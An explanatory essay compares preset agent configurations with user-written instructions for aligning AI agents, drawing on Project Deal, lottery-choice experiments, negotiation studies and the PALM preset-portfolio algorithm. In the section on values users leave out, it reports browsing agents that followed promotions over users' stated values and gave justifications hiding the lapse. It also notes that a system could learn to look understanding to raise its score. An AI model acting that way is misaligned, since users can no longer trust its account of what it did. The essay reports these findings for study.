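# Aligning an AI agent by choosing a preset or by writing your own instructions

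## Choosing a preset and writing instructions: the two methods

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as booking travel, answering mail or selling a used bicycle. The person it acts for is the user, and an agent that makes decisions in the user's place is a delegate. Most such decisions involve trade-offs, so the agent needs some account of what the user cares about. The user can provide one by picking a preset or by writing instructions. A preset is an agent configuration, persona or block of text that somebody else prepared and that the user takes as it is. Writing instructions means stating one's own goals, priorities and limits, as text or as settings.

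Presets and user-written instructions are often technically the same thing. A language model usually works from a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for how to behave throughout a conversation or task. According to Anthropic's documentation, a preset "output style" in Claude Code, its programming agent, changes the system prompt, and a style the user writes goes into the same prompt. The important difference is who writes the instructions and what that person knows. The writer of a preset may understand agents very well but doesn't know the individual user. Users know their own wishes better than anyone, but seldom manage to write them all down.

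### A flight to book

For example, suppose a user wants an agent to book a flight and cares about price, travel time and emissions. Weights that add up to 1 express how much each aim counts. This user's true weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for emissions, written (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Four flights are on sale, each with a score from 0 to 1 on every aim. A score of 1 is best, so a high emissions score means a cleaner flight. A flight's value to the user is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight for that aim.

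| Flight | Price | Time | Emissions | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.59 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.375 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.685 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.53 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.19 = 0.67 |

An ideal agent would book B, but no real agent has the user's true weights. It uses either the weights in a preset or those it infers from the user's words. Suppose the menu of presets offers Cheapest, Balanced and Fastest. The user could instead write "buy the cheapest" or "cheap, but no long journeys". The agent reads the second as 0.6 on price, 0.4 on time and nothing on emissions. Each agent does the same sum with its own weights and books the flight with the highest total. The loss in the last column is B's value to the user minus that of the flight the agent booked.

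| What the agent has | Weights | A | B | C | D | Books | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset: Cheapest | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.635 | A | 0.095 |
| Preset: Balanced | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.467 | 0.65 | 0.567 | 0.717 | D | 0.015 |
| Preset: Fastest | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.685 | 0.87 | 0.635 | C | 0.155 |
| "Buy the cheapest" | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A | 0.095 |
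| "Cheap, but no long journeys" | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | B | 0 |

Either method can give the better result. A user who picks Balanced does better than one who writes "buy the cheapest", but worse than one who writes "cheap, but no long journeys". Yet that second instruction describes the user less accurately than Balanced does. It leaves out emissions, and its weights are further from the true ones (the gaps add up to 0.4, against 0.33 for Balanced). It does better because the omission happens not to matter on this day. If flight B sells out, the best remaining flight is D. With Balanced, the agent still books D and now loses nothing, while with "cheap, but no long journeys" it books A, at a loss of 0.08.

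This is why "fit" below means how well the agent's decisions serve the user's own values, not how closely a preset or a text resembles those values. Fit is also different from how satisfied the user feels. A user who ends up with flight A may be content without ever having looked at flight B.

The flight example separates two problems: a menu can have poor coverage, or it can make the best preset hard to find. Coverage is the extent to which a menu holds a nearly ideal preset for every user. It is good for this user, since Balanced comes within 0.015 of the ideal. But this user cares most about price and might pick "Cheapest" because of its label, which would lose about six times as much value. A longer menu could improve coverage but make the best preset harder to find. Choice overload occurs when extra options lead people to choose less often, choose worse or feel less satisfied. The curator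 decides which presets are on the menu, their order, and which is the default, the preset that applies when the user does nothing. A curator who dropped only Balanced would raise this user's smallest possible loss from 0.015 to 0.095.

### Methods in between

Few products offer only a list of presets or only an empty text box. The methods in between can be ordered by how much the user has to supply.

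Using sliders is close to picking a preset, because the company has already decided what can vary and the user only chooses how much. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes "more" or "less" settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. A flight agent might start from equal weights and offer one slider for price, splitting the remaining weight evenly between time and emissions. No position on this slider matches a user who knows that price counts for half but cares more about time than about emissions. The truthful setting of 0.5 books D. Only a setting between about 0.54 and 0.62 books B, and anything higher books A.

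Giving examples requires more from the user. For a time, Anthropic's assistant Claude let people upload samples of their writing and generated a custom style from them, as Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* explains. A user could similarly show a flight-booking agent some past bookings. Even one booking can be informative. If the user once took B when D was available, then B must have had the higher total, which means that emissions can't have had a weight above 0.25. The user doesn't have to give a number or even realise that emissions are at issue. But the agent has to assume that the old booking reflected the user's values and not a rush to get to a meeting.

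Editing a preset falls between choosing one and writing instructions from scratch. The user starts with someone else's text and changes what doesn't suit them. Claude Code has a version of this too. People who write their own output style can choose whether to keep the built-in software engineering instructions.

### What users can pick and write today

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can keep the Default personality or pick one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.1 models, Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the company offers a range because "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". Changing personality affects ChatGPT's manner but not its capabilities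 or safety rules, OpenAI states on its help page, and the chosen tone doesn't necessarily carry over into emails or code that the user asks for. Plus and Pro subscribers also have a slider for how much thought goes into each answer.

Users can write custom instructions for anything the presets don't cover. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, these apply to all of a user's chats and can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans, or 5,000 on the more expensive ones. The lower limit allows roughly 250 words. Custom instructions can override the chosen personality where the two conflict.

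None of the seven personalities would determine how an agent weighs a ticket's price against its emissions. Friendly perhaps comes closest, because it is supposed to bring up trade-offs and occasionally ask clarifying questions, which might lead the user to mention emissions. For agents that act on their own, OpenAI has so far relied on the user's own words. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", always-on agents inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do by itself. By December dots were reaching Plus subscribers, and Tom's Guide, in *Stop prompting ChatGPT*, was advising readers to learn to delegate.

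Anthropic is moving further from presets, at least in its general assistant. It is removing Claude's styles menu and the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles, and keeping only Learning, as an optional add-on called a skill. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* suggests that users who miss the old styles can describe the same behaviour in their instructions. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*, those instructions apply across the whole account, and users can add separate ones for a single project. Claude Code still has a menu of built-in styles. Anthropic's *Output styles* lists Proactive, Concise, Explanatory and Learning, besides the default.

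So on today's leading assistants, the choice between using a preset and writing your own instructions is mostly about tone. These two companies don't yet offer ordinary users a menu of presets with different aims, like the three flight presets, though such a menu is easy to imagine.

### Four ways to measure fit

To say which method fits better, one has to measure fit, and the available measures can disagree.

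The most direct test is to compare the agent's decisions with the user's own later choices. After the agent books a flight, the user sees the same four options, and we check whether they pick the same one. This test is simple and needs no theory of weights, but it is crude. If the user picks B, booking D and booking C both count as misses, although D is almost as good as B and C is the worst of the four.

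What people say they want (their stated preferences) can differ from what their choices suggest (their revealed preferences), which raises the question of which to trust. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with a teacher who has always refused thesis extensions. While the teacher is away, a student asks for one after a family emergency, and the teacher's digital assistant declines, following precedent. The teacher would have said yes. The paper distinguishes values, which guide a person across situations, from goals, which belong to a particular task, and preferences, which rank the options at hand. The assistant had learned the teacher's pattern of preferences but missed the value of caring for students. Asking the teacher about the case afterwards would expose this mistake, whereas checking the assistant against old emails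 would miss it because the refusal matched past decisions.

The flight table reports loss against the ideal agent. If w is the list of the user's true weights and x is the list of a flight's scores, the flight's value is w·x, the sum of each score times its weight. The loss is the highest w·x among the available flights minus the w·x of the flight booked. Averaged over many bookings, this gives a fine-grained measure, since a flight almost as good as the best one adds only a small loss. Calculating the loss requires knowing w. In a simulation the researcher sets w, but for a real person it has to come from a questionnaire or past choices, and any errors in those carry over into the loss.

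A researcher can also measure results, such as money saved, hours travelled or deals closed. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each person's answers shaped the system prompt of an agent, which then traded real belongings with the other agents without human intervention. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model closed about two more deals on average. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another.

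However, results measure how well an agent fits its user only to the extent that the researcher picks results the user cares about, and users may care about more than money. One participant wanted the agent to come across as nice and not as a haggler, because the other traders were colleagues. A lower price might have been exactly right for that person.

The remaining option is self-report, which means asking users whether the agent acted on their values. Researchers wrote their own questions for this until Hegemann and colleagues published a tested questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, in October 2026. They gathered 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires, trimmed them to 274, and kept the 106 that seven experts rated as relevant. They recruited 673 people in the US and the UK, of whom 601 passed the checks and finished. Each person watched or read one of six scenarios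 and rated every statement on a five-point scale. The scenarios included a self-driving car, a travel-planning chatbot and a care robot that enforces health goals against the patient's will. After discarding careless answers, the researchers analysed 518 responses to see which statements' ratings rose and fell together.

The statements fell into two clusters. Value understanding is whether the agent seems to grasp what matters to the user ("knows why I prefer a certain action"). Value manifestation is whether its actions show that understanding. The manifestation statements are all negative ("led me away from what I wanted"), so they are reverse-scored. The final version has eight statements for understanding and five for manifestation. The overall score is the mean of the two cluster averages, so each cluster counts equally. A short form has six statements.

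The scale does pick up obvious failures. In another test, some participants saw a chatbot plan a budget trip to London, England, while others saw it answer the same request with a trip to London, Ontario, that ignored the budget. Manifestation scores differed by almost a full standard deviation, and understanding scores by about half of one. The wrong city is easy to notice, but noticing that an agent chose flight D instead of B requires doing the sums, and participants in Project Deal mostly missed differences that were a good deal larger. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 out of 7 when the stronger model had made them and 4.06 when the weaker one had. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the outcome with the stronger model and 11 preferred the outcome with the weaker one, which is not far from chance. Some of the 11 may have had good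 reasons that prices don't capture, but the simpler explanation is that people who see only the result their agent got have little to compare it with.

Hegemann and colleagues raise a second worry themselves. Their participants mostly judged scripted scenarios, not agents working on the participants' own affairs. If a company trained a system to raise its score on the scale, the system might learn to appear understanding without understanding anything. The researchers recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

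## What people leave out when they write their own instructions

ChatGPT's free plan gives users room for about 250 words of custom instructions, but most people would probably write less. In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 267 Americans told an AI agent how to choose between gambles for them, with real money at stake. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words. A text that short leaves the agent to guess most of what the user wants, though a few words can be enough, as "cheap, but no long journeys" was for getting the right flight. People leave things out for different reasons, and more effort would prevent only some of these omissions.

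### Wishes too obvious to mention

People may leave out a wish because it seems too obvious to state. In Project Deal, an office market run by Anthropic, one agent judged its owner's taste well but bought him the same model of snowboard he already had. Claude had asked people what they wanted in interviews of under ten minutes, and few people would use that time to explain that they don't want a duplicate of something they own.

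An agent has to fill such gaps itself. To study how agents do this, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built working copies of six kinds of website, including flight booking, car rental and restaurant search, and gave four web-browsing agents 14 tasks to do on them. Some instructions included one of 12 values or preferences, and others included none. Without any, the agents took the shortest route to a result and leaned towards frugality and conformity. A thrifty, conventional user therefore loses little by leaving those values out, but anyone else has to write more to override the agent's defaults.

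Writing a value down did change what the agents did. They used more of the relevant search filters, and their results reflected the value. But on six of the tasks, the researchers had added promotions such as discount labels and best-seller badges, and these often overrode the user's stated values. The agents then gave justifications that hid the lapse. An agent can therefore fail to follow a value even when the user remembers to include it.

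### Situations nobody foresaw

Other gaps appear only when something happens that the writer hadn't thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying an agent's aims to drafting a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list every contingency, and even the foreseeable ones may not be worth the effort of writing down.

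Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that the employer and a court would both expect care with the employer's property. A robot with a reward for each box delivered, and no other information, has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI researchers should try to build systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on shared norms.

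In 2018 that was mostly an aspiration. Today's language models have learned many implied terms from human writing, so a modern agent would probably spare the vase. The argument now applies mainly to matters that have no settled custom. Nearly everyone wants vases left intact, but people disagree about whether avoiding a night in an airport is worth another $60, and an agent can't infer its user's preference from a general norm. An agent can fill some of these gaps by asking as they come up, but the agents in Project Deal had no chance to ask.

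### How the model takes the words

Even when people state everything they want, the model may not respond as they expect. Early research on prompt writing, such as *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023) by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, found that people without AI training instructed a chatbot much as they would a person, and drew broad conclusions from one or two attempts. Those findings are now mostly of historical interest because models were far weaker then, and the more recent evidence concerns agents that bargain.

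In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide if they agreed, and neither side gained anything if they didn't. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. The researchers showed participants examples of good and bad instructions and let them run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting. Participants' bonuses depended only on how much money their agents won.

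This meant everyone had the same goal, and differences in taste shouldn't have affected the results. The agents also had the same facts about the car. Yet the outcomes were more spread out than when people negotiated over the same car themselves, which suggests that something besides the goal and the facts affected them.

Some of the detailed figures come from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers and uses the experiment to promote them. By its account, 299 people wrote instructions and 304 others negotiated in person, and the variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents. Even splits made up about 35% of deals negotiated in person and about 14% of those negotiated by agents. In a podcast interview, *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas explained that people tend to split the difference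 out of habit, which keeps outcomes close together. Agents mostly don't unless they are told to, and only a few participants told them to.

Language models are partly random, so identical instructions would also have produced some variation. But about 73% of the variation depended on who wrote the instructions, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, also called *Agentic Interactions*. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording accounted for 63%, and measured traits such as demographics and personality for about 17%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. According to eLLMo, women got worse results than men when selling in person but better results when selling through agents, although the agents had no information about who had instructed them.

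Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal "machine fluency". Bronevetsky's notes give some idea of what it involves. Good prompts described the overall goal and a strategy for reaching it, whereas poor ones set rigid limits, such as a minimum and maximum price, which people find easy to write.

People can also be wrong about which wording will work. In February 2025, entrants in an international contest wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The researcher Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. In Project Deal, one participant asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found that aggressive instructions made no significant difference to whether items sold or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from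 the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

Project Deal and the car experiment seem to conflict. Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that the model mattered much more than the instructions. In the car experiment, Imas and colleagues found that the instructions mattered a great deal and a better model made little difference. One likely reason is that participants in Project Deal were interviewed instead of writing their own prompts, which would have evened out differences in writing skill. They were also employees of an AI company, so they weren't a typical group.

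The car experiment has its own limits as evidence about fit. It tested how well people could direct an agent towards a goal someone else had set, in a contest where one side's gain was the other's loss. A participant could express what they wanted clearly and still fail because their bargaining strategy was bad. Imas describes the result as an existence proof. When Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that specialised bargaining agents would remove much of the dependence on wording, Imas agreed.

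### Preferences that form while choosing

The user may also not have a settled preference to write down. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets. For example, the safer bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

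The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the dollars when naming a price. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. If that is right, writing instructions is another way of asking people what they want, and their answer may differ from what they would choose when looking at real options. The economics blog Knowledge Problem makes a similar point about agents, that some of what a person knows comes out only when they see a result and think, "That's not what I meant".

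The difference between writing and choosing may also be systematic. In the same podcast interview, Imas described an unfinished study with Leo Bernstein that first measures people's preferences, such as their willingness to wait for a reward, and then has them program an agent to choose from the same options. So far, people give the agent the preferences they would like to have rather than the ones they act on.

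Suppose someone who rarely saves writes "put money aside every month". An agent that obeys will save more often than that person would have, so a test of fit that compares its choices with the person's own will count each deposit as a mistake. But the instruction may reflect the person's values better than their spending does. Imas compares this to asking whether the real you is the one who bought the gym membership or the one who stayed in bed the next morning.

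### Showing compared with telling

Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent learns more from what people write or from what they choose. Their subjects first picked one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six came from a family of problems on which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. The subjects then wrote a prompt for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own choices.

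Afterwards the subjects made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would grade the agents against those choices. The bonus came from a single lottery, and there was a three-in-four chance that an agent had picked it, so a useless prompt could cost its author money. For each subject, the researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 earlier choices and another copy only the prompt. They also tried giving the model less information, or different text.

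| What the agent had | Share of new choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two of the subject's easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude drafted from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 of the subject's choices | 74% |

Two choices from the hard problems, or two from the unusual family, were enough to match the prompt. Easy problems are less informative because almost everyone answers them the same way.

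The gap of three percentage points is small, amounting to less than half a decision per person over 13 decisions. But compared with the 65% that the agent managed with no information, the prompts added six points and the choices added nine, so the improvement from the choices was 50% larger. Claude also seems to have used the choices well, since a standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same choices, predicted 75%. Some of the remaining errors probably arose because the subjects were inconsistent. Four of the hard problems came from earlier work by Agranov and Ortoleva, who had found that people often answer differently when asked the same question again.

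Written instructions could have conveyed nearly everything the choices did. Claude's drafts did about as well as the choices, even though Claude had the same information and instructions as the subjects, so the subjects' difficulty was mostly in turning their preferences into text. Claude's drafts averaged 1,546 characters, six times as long as the human ones and slightly too long for ChatGPT's free plan. "Highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in what the subjects wrote as in Claude's drafts, and "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

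The results varied a lot from person to person. The choices were the better guide for 46% of people, the prompt was better for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (figures are rounded). The gap was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, and larger among people whose choices showed the patterns that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

For example, suppose you can have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. Then suppose you can have either a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Many people choose the $30 in the first case and the 20% chance of $40 in the second, but the second pair is just the first with both chances divided by four. In the standard theory, a person assigns each prize a value u and multiplies it by its probability. Choosing the certain $30 means that u(30) is greater than 0.8 × u(40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25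 × u(30) greater than 0.2 × u(40), so the same person should prefer the 25% chance of $30.

The six unusual problems gave each subject four chances to show this kind of reversal. A quarter of the subjects showed none, and for them choices and prompts worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.1 points with the prompt but only 2.6 with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more complicated preferences, which depend on how they feel about probabilities as well as prizes. Someone can act on such a preference without being able to describe it.

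People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Before seeing the new problems, each subject had to decide whether an agent should work from their choices or from their prompt. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most subjects (82%) picked the agent they thought would do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the prompt believed it was the better guide when on average it was worse, and those who picked the choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the advantage.

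That finding needs some caution, because with only 13 problems, one lottery can determine which agent counts as more accurate. Some of the subjects' "wrong" picks were therefore unpredictable bad luck. The subjects also had no feedback to learn from. Still, a company couldn't safely assume that the users who prefer to write instructions are the ones who write them well.

When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were much the same, but GPT-5.4 was worse than Claude at drafting prompts. It predicted 71% of the choices with its own drafts, no better than with the subjects' prompts, and 74% with Claude's drafts. The models also differed when the prompt and the past choices pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang think this reflects how the companies train their models, which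 is plausible, though they didn't test it. A user who supplies both instructions and past choices can't be sure which the model will follow.

The design favored agents with the choices, because most of the new easy and hard problems were slight variations on the old ones, so these agents had already seen answers to nearly the same questions. This can't fully explain the gap, which was at least as wide on the unusual problems, where the probabilities had changed much more. But all the problems were gambles for money, and an agent that booked travel might get less help from a record of old decisions about something else.

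The results also don't show that choosing a preset is better than writing instructions. The subjects chose between lotteries, not agents, so the comparison favours showing preferences through choices over describing them in writing. The closest thing to a preset was the agent that had no information about its user, and the subjects' prompts beat it by six points.

However, the result with two choices suggests that a small menu could work. Two questions with two possible answers each sort people into at most four groups, so if an agent that knows only those answers does as well as one with a prompt, four ready-made agents could too, provided each person got the right one. Ellis and Huang didn't test this, and gambles for money are simpler than most of what people want from an agent.

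### What only writing can do

A list of presets includes only what its curator thought of. In Project Deal, a participant named Rowan asked for an agent that would bargain like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, at one point wiping away a tear over a folding bike. Another participant, Mikaela, told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. A third had her agent offer a free day with her dog. Her agent arranged it with another participant's agent, and the two people and the dog went through with it. A list of presets probably wouldn't include any of these wishes, and records of past purchases wouldn't have revealed them.

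Writing is also the natural way to state an exception or give a reason. The digital assistant that refused a student's thesis extension had plenty of examples of the teacher's behaviour, but none involving a family emergency. The instruction "Be strict, but not when someone is in real trouble" would have been enough. Past choices can reveal an exception only if the situation has come up before, and even then the agent has to work out what made that case different. As Ellis and Huang note, a written statement can in principle be as precise as its author likes, while a limited number of choices usually fits more than one preference.

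Better models should be able to do more with short instructions. A capable agent can infer that someone who asks for the cheapest flight would still rather not spend 30 hours in transit, because hardly anyone would want that. The duplicate snowboard suggests that Claude could already infer a lot from a brief interview. The experiments don't yet show steady progress, since GPT-5.4 got about as much from people's prompts as the older Claude Opus 4.5 did. But lotteries may be a poor test, because common sense is little help in guessing how much risk a particular person enjoys.

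This kind of inference works best when people are alike. Suppose two users both write "buy the cheapest", but only one would pay $40 more to avoid a night in an airport. An agent that has only those words, however capable, must treat both users the same way, so one of them will get the wrong flight.

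## How many presets it takes to serve everyone

Suppose a company wants a menu of flight-booking presets that leaves no user badly served. With the four flights from the earlier example, the presets Cheapest, Balanced and Fastest book A, D and C, but not B. The user this menu serves worst has weights of about 0.56 for price, 0.43 for time and 0.01 for emissions. Flight B is worth 0.73 to that user and the best flight on the menu is worth 0.61, so the user loses about a sixth of B's value. A fourth preset with weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would book B and remove the loss for all users, because every user's best flight is one of the four.

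That count holds for a single day. Tomorrow's flights will be different, and an agent that answers mail has no fixed list of options. The general question is how many presets a menu needs before every user, whatever their weights, has a nearly ideal one. This question concerns only the menu and makes the big assumption that each user ends up with the best preset for them.

### Nearly ideal for every set of weights

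Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, study this question for language models. Their presets are policies, the term in reinforcement learning for any fixed way of behaving. In most cases a policy here is a separately trained model. There are d aims, such as helpfulness and brevity, and for each aim a reward model, which is a program that scores responses. Let s₁(π) be policy π's average score on the first aim over many prompts, s₂(π) its average on the second, and so on. For a user with weights w₁ to w_d, the policy's value is

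J_w(π) = w₁s₁(π) + … + w_d s_d(π) − f(π)

where f(π) is an optional penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, this is the same sum as in the flight table, averaged over many tasks.

Let opt_w be the highest value that any available policy reaches for the weights w. A menu is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, it contains some policy π with

J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × opt_w − δ

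With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, for example, a user whose ideal agent would be worth 0.7 is sure to find a preset worth at least 0.61. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every w, so a menu that suits 99% of users perfectly still fails if the remaining 1% fall outside the tolerance.

If ε and δ are both zero, the result is an older idea, the convex coverage set, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as a set with an exactly optimal policy for every set of weights. The four flights form such a set. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) explains that a convex coverage set can be small even when infinitely many policies are each optimal for somebody, because a menu needs only one optimal policy per user and many users can share the same one.

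### How PALM builds a menu

Kim and colleagues' algorithm is called PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs). The designer sets two tolerances, μ and α, and PALM then works in three steps.

PALM first picks a finite grid of weights to stand for the infinitely many possible ones. The levels rise by a fixed percentage. In one experiment they start at 0.2 and rise in steps of 40%, which gives 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1, plus zero. PALM sets one aim at 1 and tries the other at every level, then does the same the other way round. It then divides each pair by its sum, so that (1, 0.2) becomes (0.83, 0.17). With two aims and seven levels, this makes 13 sets of weights.

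PALM uses percentage steps because evenly spaced ones can distort small weights. With even steps of 0.1, a user's weight of 0.05 on some aim may be doubled to 0.1. Percentage steps alone would never reach zero, so PALM steps down only as far as α and then goes straight to zero.

The second step is to get policies for as few of these weights as possible, because each one may require a training run. Once PALM has a policy's scores, it can calculate that policy's value for any weights with simple arithmetic. It can also calculate an upper limit on the value of a policy it hasn't trained. Suppose the policy trained only for the first aim scores 0.9 on it and 0.5 on the second, while the one trained only for the second aim scores 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second. A user who weights the aims equally would get 0.7 from either policy. No policy can beat 0.9 on the first aim or 0.8 on the second,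 so that user's ideal policy has a value of at most 0.85. The existing policies therefore provide at least 82% of the best possible value. If the tolerance is 20%, PALM trains nothing new. If it is 10%, PALM has to train a new policy, starting with the weights that have the largest shortfall.

Finally, PALM prunes its set of policies, because some from early in the search may have become redundant. It lists the grid points that each policy serves within the tolerance. It then keeps the policy with the longest list, crosses off those points, and repeats until every point has a policy.

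### Millions in theory, a handful in practice

Kim and colleagues prove that the finished menu never contains more than

d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where ln is the natural logarithm. The part in brackets is an upper limit on the number of levels in the grid. One aim is always at 1 and each of the other d − 1 aims can be at any level, which explains the exponent, and the d in front counts the ways to choose the aim that is at 1. With μ = α = 0.1, the bracket comes to 2 + 60 × 2.303, or about 140.2.

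| Aims | Calculation | Most presets PALM could need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 140.2 | about 280 |
| 3 | 3 × 140.2² | about 59,000 |
| 4 | 4 × 140.2³ | about 11 million |

Even 11 million presets would come with a poor guarantee. The theorem allows ε to be as large as 2μ, or 0.2, and δ to be as large as 3dα times the highest total score that any policy can reach across all aims (more if there is a penalty for drifting). That is 0.6 times the highest total for two aims and 1.2 times for four. If scores can't be negative, any model would meet the guarantee for four aims, because δ would exceed the highest possible total. Reducing δ to a tenth of the highest total for four aims would require an α of about 0.008, which would raise the limit to nearly 97 million presets.

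This bound is an upper limit, so a menu may need fewer presets. The proof counts grid points as if each needed its own preset. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes an older grid bound by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that also grows exponentially with the number of aims.

The experiments came out very differently. Kim and colleagues ran PALM on four tasks, and these were the largest menus they reported:

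| Task | Aims | Grid points | Policies tried | Menu size | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Brevity, helpfulness | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Safety | Helpfulness, safety | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Assistant | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% |
| HelpSteer | Four aims, including coherence and safety | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% |

The worst loss is the largest percentage by which the menu fell short of the best policy, across 20 to 200 sets of weights that PALM hadn't used. For the HelpSteer task, which draws on the dataset of prompts and rated responses of the same name, PALM tried about a dozen of 14,911 possible models and kept five.

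Smaller menus did quite well too. With only two HelpSteer models, the worst loss was 17.6%, but the average was 5.3%. On the safety task, adding a second model cut the worst loss from 44% to 5.4%. So a second preset can help a lot, while further presets mostly help people with unusual weights.

Choosing the presets carefully also mattered. Five HelpSteer models with evenly spaced weights had a worst loss of 14.6%, and five with random weights had a worst loss of 41%. This comparison slightly favors PALM, because its presets were the best combination from a dozen models, while the alternatives were limited to five models each. When Kim and colleagues applied the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, the results were still generally worse than PALM's.

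These numbers don't show that five presets could serve the public. The "users" were random sets of weights, and the judges were reward models. The ideal policy for each user was whatever the same training method produced for those exact weights. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

### Why a few models go so far

The main reason is that one policy can be nearly ideal for many different weights. The users with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 0) have noticeably different values, but both want flight B. A grid treats them as separate cases, whereas a menu needs separate presets for them only if the difference would change what the agent should do.

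Overlap between aims can also reduce the number of presets needed. If clear answers always scored as more helpful, moving weight from clarity to helpfulness would change nothing, and the designer could drop one of the two. Overlap probably contributed little to the result with four HelpSteer aims, because Kim and colleagues had compared 2,380 combinations and picked the one with the least overlap.

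Overlap matters more for their next test. The HelpSteer reward model scores 19 qualities, and they tested the menus built for four of these qualities on all 19. The worst loss rose only from 17.6% to 20.6% with two models, and from 14.2% to 16.7% with three. For comparison, the theoretical limit for 19 aims has 40 digits.

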